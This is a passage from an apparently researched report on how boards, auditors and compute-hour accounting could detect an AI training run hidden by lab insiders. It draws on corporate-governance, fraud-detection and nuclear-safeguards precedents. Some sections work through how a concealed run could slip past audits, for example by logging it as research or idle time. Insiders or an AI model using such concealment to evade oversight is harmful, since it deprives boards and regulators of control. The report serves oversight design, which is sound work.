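Altman said he disagreed significantly with her recollection of events. Bret Taylor, who became chair after the dismissal, said the company was disappointed that she kept returning to the subject, and pointed to a review by the law firm WilmerHale. OpenAI has described ChatGPT as a low-key research preview. ChatGPT used a version of a model that was already available to software developers, so people at the company may not have thought its release needed the board's attention.

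WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust between Altman and the board. It found that the board had not dismissed him over concerns about product safety, the pace of development, the company's finances or its statements to investors. It concluded that the board had the discretion to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct "did not mandate removal". OpenAI didn't publish the full report, and the summary doesn't say whether each of Toner's claims was true.

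This case shows one way directors can learn things that managers haven't told them, although it didn't involve a hidden training run and the directors were not an audit committee. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a board member, later testified in a lawsuit that he had written a 52-page memo about Altman for the independent directors. He said much of the evidence came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. The directors therefore heard from senior colleagues of the chief executive who had seen the relevant messages and were willing to share them.

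Anyone could see that the company had released ChatGPT. A hidden run has no public release, so directors would depend even more on a colleague coming forward, and the insiders would presumably have told as few colleagues as possible.

The aftermath of Altman's dismissal might also discourage other boards. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave, and he was back in his job within five days. Toner and Tasha McCauley, who had both voted to dismiss him, left the board. Directors who suspect a popular chief executive of hiding a model would have to consider whether the staff would support them, and without strong evidence the staff probably wouldn't.

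### Who chooses the directors

Audit committee members must be independent of management, but they still owe their seats to whoever elects the board. This matters most if the people suspected of hiding a run control that vote.

**Anthropic.** The trust and the founders, through their special share, together choose the whole board, and The Tech Portal notes that public shareholders can't outvote either. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each continuing founder has one vote on how to use the share. If only one founder were hiding a run, the other six could outvote that person.

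If most of the founders were involved, the trust would be the check on them. It can't directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out, but the four directors it elects could do so by majority vote. If one of the trust's seats were empty, the board could tie three to three, and loops reports that under the charter in force before the listing, the chief executive broke ties. The trust's agreement was not public in October 2026, so outsiders couldn't tell exactly how shareholders might dissolve it.

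Independent directors can also have money at stake. Another Financial Express article reports that a charitable fund set up by Hastings, the lead independent director, expressed interest in buying up to $300 million of Anthropic's shares at the listing. That is about 0.03% of the company, far below the 10% in the SEC's test. A director with an interest of this size might be a little reluctant to announce bad news but also keen to know about it.

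**Alphabet.** Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold shares with ten votes each and together had just over half the votes in 2025. Neither runs the company day to day, although Brin has gone back to working on its AI models. If managers at Google DeepMind hid a run, the audit committee could investigate them without confronting the people who elect its members. That seems the most favourable arrangement of the four for the committee, as long as the founders weren't involved.

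Mark Zuckerberg is Meta's chief executive and held about 61% of the shareholder votes in 2025. He can't sit on the audit committee, but he can decide who is on the board. If the committee suspected him and investigated, he could replace all its members at the next annual meeting.

Elon Musk is in a similar position at SpaceX, which now owns xAI. Before SpaceX listed, he reportedly had about 79% of the votes with roughly 42% of the shares. The listing raised up to $85.7 billion at a valuation of about $1.77 trillion, so the new shares were only about 5% of the company. Unless SpaceX also changed its voting arrangements, he still chooses the board.

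A controlling shareholder can't quietly force a dissenting director out of a listed company. If a director resigns because of a disagreement over the company's operations, policies or practices, the company must report it in a public SEC filing within four business days. It must also file any letter the director writes about the disagreement. If the company changes auditor, it must announce the change and disclose any recent disagreements with the auditor over accounting or the scope of the audit. A private lab's directors can resign without any public notice, and a confidentiality agreement may stop them from explaining why.

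## How often is concealed spending caught, and by whom?

There is no public record of a financial audit, finance department or audit committee exposing a hidden AI training run. This is only weak evidence that hidden runs don't happen, because a successfully hidden run would leave no public record, and a lab that caught one would have little reason to announce it. The lab's auditor would normally have to keep the finding confidential too.

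The lack of known cases isn't much evidence that audits fail, since perhaps nobody has tried to hide a training run. Only a handful of companies can afford to spend a billion dollars on one model, and only in the last few years.

The closest available evidence is about other things insiders have hidden, mostly thefts, bribes and false profits. These usually distort the accounts, so their detection rates probably overstate the chance of catching a training run that the accounts correctly record as research.

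### Who finds ordinary fraud

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), a professional body for investigators, surveys its members every two years about frauds that people commit against their own employers. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries. The table leaves out some of the less common ways these frauds were discovered.

| How the fraud came to light | Share of cases |
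|---|---|
| Tip | 43% |
| Internal audit | 15% |
| Management review | 13% |
| Examining documents | 5% |
| Reconciling accounts | 5% |
| Accident | 4% |
| External audit | about 2% |

External auditors found fewer of these frauds than were found by accident, even though external audits were common among the victims. In each of Asia-Pacific, Latin America, the Middle East and eastern Europe, at least 85% of the victim organisations had one.

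A better explanation is that most of the frauds were tiny by an auditor's standards. The median loss was $104,000, and an auditor with a materiality threshold of $100 million has no reason to look for a loss that small. The frauds that external auditors did find were larger, with a median loss of $334,000, compared with $138,000 for those found through tips. A billion-dollar fraud would be about 10,000 times the overall median, so external auditors would probably catch one more often than the 2% suggests.

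Tips look less likely to expose a hidden run than ordinary fraud. Employees supplied 55% of fraud tips, customers 21% and vendors 11%. Customers would not know about an unreleased model, and a cloud provider would see only that the lab was using its chips. That leaves employees, and the people hiding the run would try to let very few of them know.

Detection is also slow. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it, and the typical fraud by an owner or executive lasted 23. Only a third of frauds were detected within six months. If a 100-day training run were discovered a year after it started, it would have finished almost nine months earlier.

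The survey has several limits as a guide to detection:

- ACFE asked each investigator to describe the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The investigation had to be complete, and the investigator had to be reasonably sure who was responsible. Frauds that nobody found are missing, and so are unsolved ones.
- About 22% of the respondents were internal auditors and only 2% were external auditors. This may make internal audit look somewhat better than it is.
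- ACFE defines occupational fraud as using one's job for personal enrichment. Insiders who wanted a model rather than money might not count.

ACFE's closest category to a hidden training run is the theft or misuse of assets other than cash, which appeared in 23% of cases and had a median loss of $75,000. But ACFE doesn't report theft and misuse separately, and theft, unlike misuse, leaves an item missing.

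### Fraud at large companies

Large listed companies resemble an AI lab more closely than the typical victim in the ACFE survey does. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at US companies with more than $750 million in assets. They drew the cases from shareholder lawsuits filed between 1996 and 2004 and worked out who first exposed each fraud.

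No single group dominated. Employees caught about 17% of the cases, the media and industry regulators 13% each, auditors 10% and the SEC 7%. Auditors caught a larger share than in the ACFE survey, as one would expect with larger frauds, although the two studies count detection differently.

Financial rewards seemed to encourage employees to report fraud. In healthcare, where a whistleblower can often claim a share of what the government recovers, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said they had been fired, had quit under pressure or had their duties changed significantly. An engineer who reported a secret training run might face the same treatment with no prospect of a reward, unless the run also broke a securities law.

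These percentages describe only exposed frauds. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates how many go undetected, using the collapse of Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor. Andersen's clients all had to find new auditors in 2002, and investors and journalists became suspicious of them, so frauds already under way at these companies became much more likely to come out.

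As a simplified example, suppose investigators exposed fraud at six of every hundred former Andersen clients and at two of every hundred similar companies. If both groups committed fraud equally often, and the extra scrutiny of Andersen's clients exposed all of theirs, then the usual scrutiny exposed only a third of the fraud.

*How pervasive is corporate fraud?* estimates that roughly a third of corporate frauds are detected, and that about 10% of large listed US companies commit securities fraud in any year (95% confidence interval 7% to 14%). The paper uses "fraud" loosely, to include alleged misconduct, and repeats the calculation with several definitions.

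The method depends on Andersen's clients having been no more dishonest than other companies. If they were more dishonest, the true detection rate is higher than a third. The rate is lower if the extra scrutiny missed some frauds, which is why the economists treat their figure as an upper limit.

I would not apply the one-third figure directly to hidden training runs, which may involve no securities fraud. The more useful finding is that so much came out when people had reason to look hard at particular companies.

 

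### How often audits fall short

A better audit would have caught some of the frauds that auditors miss. Each year, PCAOB inspectors review a selection of audits by the largest firms. If they think a firm signed its opinion without enough evidence, they list the audit in Part I.A of their report.

The latest results, published in August 2026, cover inspections in 2025. *Big Four Firms Show Significant Improvement in PCAOB Audit Inspection Results* (Flook, 2026) reports a combined rate of 8% for the Big Four (Deloitte, EY, KPMG and PwC), down from 20% in 2024 and 26% in 2023. Deloitte and EY were at 5%, PwC at 9% and KPMG at 13%. Two smaller firms, BDO and Grant Thornton, had much higher rates of 34% and 33%.

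The Big Four's rate was also low a few years earlier, at 12% in 2020 and 16% in 2021, according to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year* (2025). It puts the average for all inspected firms at 46% in 2023 and 39% in 2024.

Audits may not have improved that much in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026) calculates that the trend since 2022 would have produced a rate of about 17%, not 8%. The PCAOB published a staff study explaining the previous year's smaller improvement but nothing similar for 2025.

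The improved inspection results may reflect changes in the inspectors more than changes in the audits. Accounting Today's *PCAOB inspection reports of largest audit firms show improvements* notes that the PCAOB's board and inspection programme are mostly new. Canadian Accountant reports that the regulator's budget fell by 9% in the past year and its staff by about 5%. These changes don't prove that inspectors were more lenient, and the samples are small. PwC's 9% was six audits out of 64.

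An audit can be deficient even when the accounts are correct. Inspectors also tend to pick riskier audits, so the deficiency rates don't apply to audits in general. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) cautions that inspection findings aren't a comprehensive assessment of a firm.

Audit quality matters for a hidden run mainly if somebody has recorded the cost under the wrong heading, because a careless auditor might accept the lab's usage log without testing it.

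### WorldCom: costs in the wrong account

The accounting fraud at WorldCom, an American telephone company, resembles a hidden training run whose cost somebody records in the wrong place. *Report of Investigation* (Beresford, Katzenbach and Rogers, 2003) is the fullest account, written by new directors who investigated for the board after the fraud came out. Several of the main figures, and everyone at Arthur Andersen, WorldCom's auditor, declined to speak to them or were unavailable.

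WorldCom's largest expense was line costs, the cost of carrying calls and data, much of which it paid to other phone companies. It told investors that line costs were steady at about 42% of revenue, when they were typically above 50%. To hide the difference, the finance chief, Scott Sullivan, had his staff record some of these costs as assets instead of expenses, as if WorldCom had bought equipment.

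They did this after the end of every quarter from early 2001 to early 2002, for a total of $3.5 billion. Without these entries, WorldCom would have reported a pre-tax loss in three of the five quarters. False or unsupported entries from all schemes totaled more than $9 billion from 1999 to 2002.

The entries had little paperwork behind them. In October 2001, after the third quarter had ended, the controller, David Myers, gave a colleague the amount on a Post-it note that read "assume $742 million". The entries were labelled "prepaid capacity", and other finance staff then had to invent equipment to match. Earlier, in August 2001, shortly before Andersen planned to test the account that held the first quarter's $544 million, a manager moved almost all of it into ten new assets of exactly $54.4 million each. Staff tagged them "SS Capacity", apparently after Sullivan's initials.

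Managers also had the budget staff retroactively cut the 2001 budget for line costs by $2.7 billion. Otherwise, directors comparing the budget with the results would have seen that costs were suspiciously low.

#### Why the external auditor missed it

The error was large enough for Andersen to look for. WorldCom reported revenue of about $34 billion a year, so a materiality threshold of 1% of revenue would have been about $340 million. In 2001, WorldCom wrongly recorded about $2.7 billion of line costs as assets, about eight times that threshold.

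Andersen spent roughly 15,000 hours on the 2001 audit but relied heavily on WorldCom's controls instead of testing the balances in detail. It checked one item, such as an invoice, for each of a handful of construction projects. It also compared each quarter with earlier ones and found nothing unusual, because Sullivan had chosen the false entries to keep the ratio of costs to revenue steady.

WorldCom's managers repeatedly refused to let Andersen see the computerised ledger, and stopped it from speaking to some employees. Andersen didn't report this to the audit committee, which met for as little as three to five hours a year. Accounting Today's *WorldCom Fraud may be Largest in History* quotes a statement in which Andersen said that its work had met professional standards and complained that important information about line costs "was withheld". Beresford and colleagues blame both WorldCom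 and Andersen.

#### How the internal auditors found it

WorldCom's internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, nearly found the entries in late 2001. While reviewing capital spending, they received a chart showing $2.3 billion under "Corporate", about a third of the company's total. One of them asked what kinds of projects this covered. Soon afterwards someone revised the chart to remove most of the money, and the final version explained the change in a footnote. The internal auditors didn't pursue it. They reported mostly to Sullivan, and at the time they were auditing operations, not the accounts.

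Two things changed in the spring of 2002. The chief executive, Bernard Ebbers, resigned in April, and WorldCom replaced Andersen with KPMG on 16 May, according to the Congressional Research Service's *WorldCom*. Cooper then brought forward a second review of capital spending, and events moved quickly:

1. On 29 May, a finance director explained a gap between two spending reports as "prepaid capacity". The internal auditors had apparently never heard the term.
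2. Sullivan asked Cooper to postpone the review. She carried on, and one of her managers, Gene Morse, got into the ledger and quickly found a large, round-number entry.
3. Around 12 June, Cooper took the matter to Max Bobbitt, the head of the audit committee.
4. On 17 June, Cooper and a colleague asked the accountant who had made an entry what it was for. She said she didn't know, and so did her boss, although his own e-mails show that he had known about the entries since at least July 2001. Myers, the controller, then admitted that he had no support for the entries and wouldn't create any.
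5. On 24 June, Sullivan defended the accounting to the audit committee. KPMG rejected his argument and Andersen withdrew its opinion on the 2001 accounts. WorldCom announced the error the next day.

WorldCom's internal auditors uncovered the fraud in less than a month once they had the right term to look for and access to the ledger. Many others had already seen signs of it. Robert Pierson, who worked in operations, found the entries within minutes of getting full access to the accounting system. His group was working to a capital budget of $2.4 billion for 2002 while WorldCom was telling analysts to expect about $5 billion. Salespeople at Nortel, an equipment supplier, had asked why they weren't getting their share of the spending.

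Many finance employees also knew or suspected that the accounting was wrong. Some refused to make entries or looked for other jobs, but none took effective action to expose the fraud until spring 2002. Many told investigators that they had been afraid of losing their jobs or hadn't known of anyone independent to tell.

#### What carries over to a hidden run

If an insider moved $600 million of training costs into the cost of a new data centre, the accounts would record the data centre at $600 million more than the builders and suppliers had charged. Staff who managed the construction budget might notice, as Pierson did. The auditor would also be more likely to find the entry today, because auditors must now test journal entries in every audit, partly as a result of cases like the one Pierson noticed.

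Labelling a training run as customer work would be harder to catch than WorldCom's entries, which were huge, round and had no purchases behind them. The hours in a job log would be real and would look like any others. An auditor could compare those hours with the tokens that customers paid for, but that check is much rougher than comparing two totals for capital spending.

Sullivan also had to change the accounts because that was his aim, but insiders who want a secret model don't need to change them if their run uses research chips.

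### Siemens: payments with a false purpose

Siemens, the German engineering group, recorded real payments in the correct amounts but gave false purposes for them. In a complaint filed in December 2008, the SEC alleged that Siemens had made at least 4,283 payments, worth about $1.4 billion, to bribe foreign officials between March 2001 and September 2007. The books described them as expenses such as consulting fees and commissions. The SEC counted another 1,185 payments, worth about $391 million, that Siemens had failed to control properly and that were used partly for commercial bribery and embezzlement.

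Many of the payments went through consultants who did little or no real consulting. Employees could also withdraw large sums from cash desks in the company's offices, and sometimes carried the money away in suitcases. Some managers signed payment approvals on sticky notes so that their names wouldn't stay on the file.

Siemens's bribes averaged about $330,000 each and about $215 million a year, while its annual sales were more than €70 billion. Even a full year's bribes would have been below a materiality threshold of 0.5% of sales. An auditor looking only for large errors could easily have missed them.

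#### The warning in 2003

According to the SEC's complaint, in November 2003 KPMG, then Siemens's auditor, flagged for review €4.12 million in cash that employees of the communications division had taken to Nigeria. A compliance lawyer at Siemens spent one day investigating. The employees told him it wasn't an isolated event, and he wrote a report warning of numerous possible violations of the law.

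The SEC said the finance chief reviewed the report that month, but no one investigated further or disciplined anyone. The full management board and the audit committee never received the report. Some employees identified in it kept paying bribes until November 2006.

In July 2003 the press had already reported that prosecutors in Milan were investigating payments by Siemens managers to win power-plant contracts from Enel, an Italian energy company. According to the complaint, senior managers failed to respond properly to several warnings like this.

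The scheme collapsed only after police searched Siemens's offices in Munich in November 2006, following inquiries by prosecutors in several countries. Siemens then hired outside lawyers to investigate and offered an amnesty to employees who came forward. In 2008 it settled with the US and German authorities. Its penalties totaled about $1.6 billion, including an earlier German fine.

#### What carries over to a hidden run

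Siemens is a reasonable match for a lab where someone gives the finance staff or the auditor a false description of a training run. The response to KPMG's question is worrying because a lab could respond the same way. If an auditor flagged the hidden run as an unexplained job on 100,000 chips, a company lawyer looked into it for a day, and an executive filed the lawyer's report away, the audit committee would hear nothing about it.

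But it would be harder to find the right item at a lab. Millions of euros in cash going to Nigeria is strange whatever the paperwork says, while a large training job is normal in an AI lab's records. Bribes also leave traces outside the company, in foreign bank accounts and with the people who received them, so prosecutors could trace the payments without Siemens's help. A training run on the lab's own chips involves no outside payment to trace.

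Recording a bribe as a consulting fee breaks the books-and-records law, but recording a secret training run as research may not, because the entry could be accurate.

### Secret use of computers

Neither WorldCom nor Siemens matches the case where insiders use computing that the accounts record correctly but don't tell anyone what it is for. The closest public examples are much smaller and involve people who mined bitcoin on their employers' computers.

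In 2014 the inspector general of the US National Science Foundation reported that a researcher had used more than $150,000 of supercomputer time at two universities to mine $8,000 to $10,000 of bitcoin. The researcher claimed to have been running tests. The universities concluded that the use was unauthorised, and the government suspended the researcher from receiving federal funds.

In 2018 the Russian authorities detained engineers at a nuclear weapons centre in Sarov who had tried to mine bitcoin on its supercomputer. The engineers had reportedly alerted the centre's security staff by connecting the machine to the internet.

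In both cases the computers were already paid for, so nobody needed a false invoice. A security alarm, not an audit, exposed the Sarov engineers. But mining bitcoin is unusual on a research supercomputer, and miners need an outside connection to collect the money. Training a model is ordinary work at an AI lab, and insiders can do it without contacting anyone outside.

Outsiders can sometimes expose a secret when they have something to examine or when staff talk. Researchers helped expose Volkswagen by measuring its cars' emissions on the road, and former Theranos employees told a reporter and regulators about faulty blood tests. Outsiders can't test a model that is never released, so exposure would depend much more on somebody inside the lab talking.

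## Could an audit be designed to check what computing was used for?

Yes, and accountants already have most of the methods. In a stocktake, auditors compare the goods a shop should have with the goods on its shelves. They could do something similar with a lab's computing time, although used hours can't be counted afterwards as goods can. The harder parts are measuring accurately enough, getting records that insiders don't control, and having a list of approved training runs to check against.

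A lab's board could commission a check on what its computing was used for without a new law. In an agreed-upon procedures engagement, an accounting firm carries out a specific list of tests and reports the results without giving an opinion. In an examination, the accountant gives an opinion on something other than the accounts, measured against stated criteria. Either way, the accountants would need a rule to compare the computing with. The rule might be that somebody outside the research group approved every training run above a certain size, and that each of those runs is on a list the directors have seen.

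### Accounting for every hour

Take the lab with a million chips again, over a quarter of 90 days. The engagement might go like this:

1. The auditors add up the hours that all the lab's owned, leased and rented chips could supply, which come to 2.16 billion.
2. They subtract the hours that the lab's records explain, such as jobs, repairs, idle time and chips waiting for installation.
3. They compare the result with electricity bills and suppliers' records.
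4. They trace the largest jobs, and a sample of the others, back to an approved project.
5. They investigate whatever remains unexplained.

The first two steps resemble the ordinary test of how a lab divides its computing costs. The main difference is the fourth step, where these auditors keep investigating a job after they know it was research.

The table shows invented figures for one quarter, in millions of accelerator-hours. In the last three columns, a hidden run uses 216 million hours that would otherwise have gone to research.

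| | No hidden run | Run missing from the log | Run recorded as idle time | Run recorded as research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Available | 2,160 | 2,160 | 2,160 | 2,160 |
| Awaiting installation | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 |
| Serving customers | 540 | 540 | 540 | 540 |
| Research | 1,260 | 1,044 | 1,044 | 1,260 |
| Repairs and failures | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Idle | 130 | 130 | 346 | 130 |
| Unexplained | 40 | 256 | 40 | 40 |

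If the run is missing from the log, the unexplained hours rise from 2% to 12% of the total, which gives the auditors something to investigate. In the other two cases the unexplained hours look normal, so the auditors have to rely on the electricity records or on tracing jobs.

#### Checking idle time against the power bill

Suppose a busy chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.5 kilowatts, and an idle one draws 0.5. A site has 150,000 chips, and its log shows 100,000 of them idle, so it should be drawing about 125 megawatts. If those 100,000 chips are training a model, the site will draw about 225 megawatts, and an auditor could detect the difference without reading any code.

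Electricity records are much less useful for showing what computing was used for. Different kinds of work draw different amounts of power, but two training runs on the same chips can produce almost the same meter readings. A lab that rents from a cloud provider may not have the power records, although the provider does.

#### Tracing jobs to approved projects

If the run is logged as research, the auditors will have to recognise it among the lab's legitimate projects. They could look at every project large enough to be the run, because there can be very few. A run of 10²⁶ operations, the size at which California's frontier AI law applies, takes about 56 million accelerator-hours if each chip does 5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. At most 22 projects could each have used that much of the 1,260 million research hours in the table.

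The auditors would first have to work out which jobs belong together. A long run is seldom a single job, since hardware fails and engineers restart the training from a saved copy. The auditors would add up all the jobs that worked on the same model and compare the total with what the board had approved. If the board had approved 50 million hours for a project and the log showed 266 million, they would have found a discrepancy that no test of the accounts would have revealed.

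The approvals must come from someone outside the research group, such as the company secretary, who keeps the board's papers. An engineer on the audit team would also need to confirm that the model fits its description. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, by Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), notes that testing models directly requires specialists, who are scarce, while traditional IT auditors can do much of the work on logs and access controls. Counting computing hours is mostly work on logs, so a team might need only a few people who understand training.

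#### Who writes the log?

The most serious objection is that the lab produces most of these records itself, and the head of research may supervise the people who keep the log. Suppliers and utilities can confirm the chips, the hours and the electricity, but not which model the lab trained. For evidence of that, the lab's software could copy each job record, as the job starts, to a store that the internal auditors look after and the research group can't edit. This would make later changes to the log visible, but it wouldn't stop someone from giving a job a false description.

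#### What it would cost

A year of this work might take 40,000 hours. At an assumed $400 an hour, that is $16 million, or about 0.2% of what Anthropic spent on computing and infrastructure in 2025. The hours are less than three times what Arthur Andersen spent on WorldCom's 2001 audit, so the engagement would be large but not unreasonable. The time engineers spend answering questions may matter more to the lab than the fee.

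The cost would be harder for smaller companies to bear. In *Schellman CEO* (2026), Avani Desai, who runs the assurance firm Schellman, warns that very expensive assessments would shut smaller developers out. Her firm sells AI assurance and would benefit from more demand for it. But small companies could be exempt from a count of computing. A company with fewer than about 6,300 chips can't supply 56 million chip-hours in a year, so it couldn't hide a run of that size on its own machines.

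### How accurate does the count have to be?

The unexplained remainder will never be exactly zero, so auditors have to decide how large it must be before they treat it as a warning. Suppose that, in quarters with nothing hidden, the remainder varies around its usual level with a standard error of 1% of all the hours. It will then be within one standard error of that level in roughly two quarters out of three.

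The auditors might accept a false alarm in 5% of quarters, which puts the alarm threshold 1.645 standard errors above the usual remainder. To have a 95% chance of setting off the alarm, the hidden run must raise the remainder by another 1.645 standard errors, or 3.29 in all. The standard error therefore has to be less than about a third of the run's share of the hours.

The 100-day run takes 2.7% of the lab's hours for the year, so an annual count needs a standard error of about 0.8% or better. If the auditors count each quarter, the run takes 10% of the hours in any quarter it fills, so a standard error of 3% is enough. If the run is split equally between two quarters, it takes 5.6% of each. The table shows the chance that the count would raise the alarm.

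| Standard error | Annual count | Quarterly count, run split over two quarters (chance in each) | Quarterly count, run fills one quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 86% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 2% | 39% | 87% | over 99% |
| 3% | 23% | 58% | 95% |
| 5% | 14% | 30% | 64% |

Errors of this size would be easy to make. If the records show 50,000 new chips as available ten days too early, they add 12 million hours that were not available, or 0.6% of the quarter's total. Inconsistent definitions could cause larger errors. Some logs count the hours a team reserved a chip, and others count the hours the chip was working. If the two differ by 5%, mixing them creates a gap of 108 million hours, half the size of the run.

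Steady errors do less harm because auditors, like finance analysts, can subtract them. But a lab that adds chips every month and keeps changing its software may have few steady errors.

Counting each data centre separately would help more than improving the measurements. At a site with 150,000 chips, a run on 100,000 of them uses two-thirds of the chip-hours, and auditors would notice that much time missing from the log even with a poor count. Separate counts would also produce more false alarms. With 20 sites and a 5% false-alarm rate at each, the auditors should expect about one false alarm a quarter. They would still need a company-wide count, since labs can train a model across several sites.

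### A threshold based on danger

Nuclear inspectors have used this arithmetic for decades. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert civil nuclear material to weapons, takes a plant's opening stock, adds what arrived, and subtracts what left and what remains at the end. It calls the difference "material unaccounted for".

The IAEA bases its threshold for missing nuclear material on what someone could make with it. Its "significant quantity" is roughly the amount at which the possibility of making a nuclear bomb can't be ruled out, allowing for losses in the process. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the reaction, for highly enriched uranium. For the low-enriched uranium in ordinary reactor fuel, which needs further enrichment before it could be used in a bomb, it is 75 kilograms of uranium-235.

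These numbers don't depend on price. Reactor fuel containing 75 kilograms of uranium-235 costs perhaps $6 million. The financial auditor of a fuel company with $10 billion of revenue might use a materiality threshold of $50 million to $100 million, and would have no reason to look for a $6 million error. The nuclear inspector uses the same threshold at every plant, regardless of the size of the company that owns it.

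A threshold for training runs could work in the same way. The 10²⁶ operations in California's law would take 56 million accelerator-hours whether the lab is Alphabet or a start-up. At $2.50 an hour, a run of that size would cost about $140 million. That is less than 2% of the materiality threshold that rules of thumb give for Alphabet, but an auditor checking what computing was used for would still look for the run.

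Auditors would also face a problem that nuclear inspectors don't, because the computing needed for a model of a given ability shrinks every year, while the amount of plutonium in a bomb doesn't. After a fourfold gain in efficiency, a threshold of 56 million hours should fall to 14 million, and the count would have to become four times as accurate.

The IAEA also bases its detection deadlines on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon. It aims to detect diverted separated plutonium within about a month and diverted low-enriched uranium within a year. By the same reasoning, a yearly audit is too slow for a 100-day training run.

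Even the IAEA can't rely on counting alone. A large plant may extract 8 tonnes of plutonium from spent fuel each year, and inspectors expect to measure this to within about 1%, an uncertainty of 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Using the 3.29 rule, a single annual count would reliably detect only a loss of more than 260 kilograms. Inspectors therefore count more often and also use cameras, seals and instruments inside the plant. The closest equivalents for a lab are limits on who can start a very large job and job records that nobody can secretly change.

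Most unexplained gaps have innocent causes. In 2005, staff at THORP, a British reprocessing plant, found discrepancies in the nuclear accounts. The cause wasn't clear from the accounts, but the discrepancies gave staff a reason to send in a camera, which led them to a broken pipe. About 83 cubic metres of dissolved fuel, containing some 160 kilograms of plutonium, had leaked into a sealed cell, probably starting the previous year.

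A lab's auditors can't measure past computing again the way inspectors can reweigh plutonium, so they depend on records made when the computing was done.

### What researchers have proposed

Several proposals for overseeing AI companies contain parts of this engagement, although none centres on a count of everything a company's chips did.

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) gives the most detailed treatment of what to count. Its principles are meant to stop developers from understating a model's size to stay below a legal threshold. The first is to count all the computing behind a project, including failed attempts, discarded versions and any "teacher" model that helped to train the final one. The paper gives the example of the Chinese company DeepSeek, which reported direct development costs of under $6 million for its V3 model,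 excluding the cost of the teacher model.

Casper and colleagues accept reasonable estimates, as accountants do, and suggest that regulators publish tolerable margins of error. They would require developers to produce an itemised report that an auditor could check. They also want separate thresholds for cost and for computing, so that each can serve as a check on the other in case of error or fraud. An audit of what computing was used for could adopt nearly all of these measures.

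Their method starts from a project that a developer has declared, so an undeclared project leaves no report to audit. It also lets developers leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, as long as they justify doing so. That exemption makes sense when deciding which laws apply to a model, since otherwise developers would have a reason to do less safety testing. In a count of the whole fleet, exempting anything would be a mistake, because "safety" would become another label that developers could use to hide computing hours.

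#### Who would do the checking, and how often

Gomez and colleagues propose that AI companies set up internal audit teams that report to the board. The teams would examine models, systems such as access controls and logging, and governance, including who can override a decision. Gomez and colleagues prefer a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in outside specialists when needed.

This arrangement partly answers the objection about secrecy. Outside auditors who can see every job a lab runs will learn a lot about its research, which competitors and foreign governments would also like to know. With an internal team, the most sensitive records can stay with a few employees. But outside specialists who see less can also vouch for less. When METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models, it relied mostly on the company's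 responses to a list of assumptions, without inspecting the underlying evidence.

Counting computing hours requires less secret information than testing a model. Auditors would mostly need only records of chips, dates, job sizes and project names, and could do the work on the lab's own premises. They would need to know more about the few projects above the threshold, and could hold security clearances for those, as the auditors of Lockheed Martin's classified contracts do.

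Annual audits are the professional norm, but Gomez and colleagues also discuss quarterly and continuous audits, and quick reviews that take six to eight weeks. They mention decisions made without the required safety approval as a possible reason for a quick review. Continuously comparing job records with approvals seems best suited to finding hidden runs, and computers could do most of it.

Their list of systems to audit covers model security, access to unreleased models, monitoring and incident response, but not adding up the computing to see whether any is missing. They do explain why paperwork isn't enough. In 2017, the credit agency Equifax had documented its risks and procedures, but staff had not fixed a known weakness that hackers then used. A lab could likewise have an excellent policy on approving training runs, but an auditor who reviewed only the policy would not know whether anyone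 had ignored it.

#### How much to trust the company

Brundage and colleagues come closest to asking for the right records, because they want outside auditors' access to include computing allocation, governance records and interviews with staff. They cite financial auditing as a precedent for showing confidential information to outsiders, and they recommend a body like the PCAOB to oversee the new auditors.

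They also sort audits into four levels by how much the auditor has to rely on the company's word. The first level matches the best current practice. At the second, auditors rely less on the company's statements and look at the organisation as a whole. They recommend this level soon for the leading developers. At the fourth and highest level, auditors could rule out "materially significant deception" by the company. Levels three and four aren't yet technically or organisationally feasible.

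Insiders hiding a run would be deceiving their own company as well as its auditors, so catching them with confidence seems to require something like the highest level. But noticing that a tenth of the computing is unaccounted for is much easier than ruling out every kind of deception, so the unexplained remainder could expose an unlogged run at the second level, provided the auditors got the number of chips from suppliers.

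The proposal's summary doesn't say how auditors would check that the allocation they see covers all the chips. Secret use by insiders also doesn't clearly fit any of the four kinds of risk the proposed audits would cover, which are deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security and wider social harms. An auditor would probably have to treat a secret run as a failure of governance that makes misuse more likely.

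#### Approval before training

An audit of use would be simplest where large runs need approval in advance. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, imagines that the US government has centralized development of the most advanced AI in a single project. A board with legal authority from Congress would decide whether the project could train a large model at a new level of computing. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals and whenever they scaled up computing by a set factor. A special inspector general could act as internal auditor, and staff could raise objections through a protected channel.

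Hastings-Woodhouse measures scale in "effective compute", which accounts for better algorithms as well as chips and hours. The leading labs' safety policies already use it, with new tests due after a twofold increase at OpenAI, a fourfold increase at Anthropic and a sixfold increase at Google DeepMind. This deals with the shrinking-threshold problem in principle, but while an auditor can count chips and hours, they would need the researchers' help to estimate how much the algorithms had improved.

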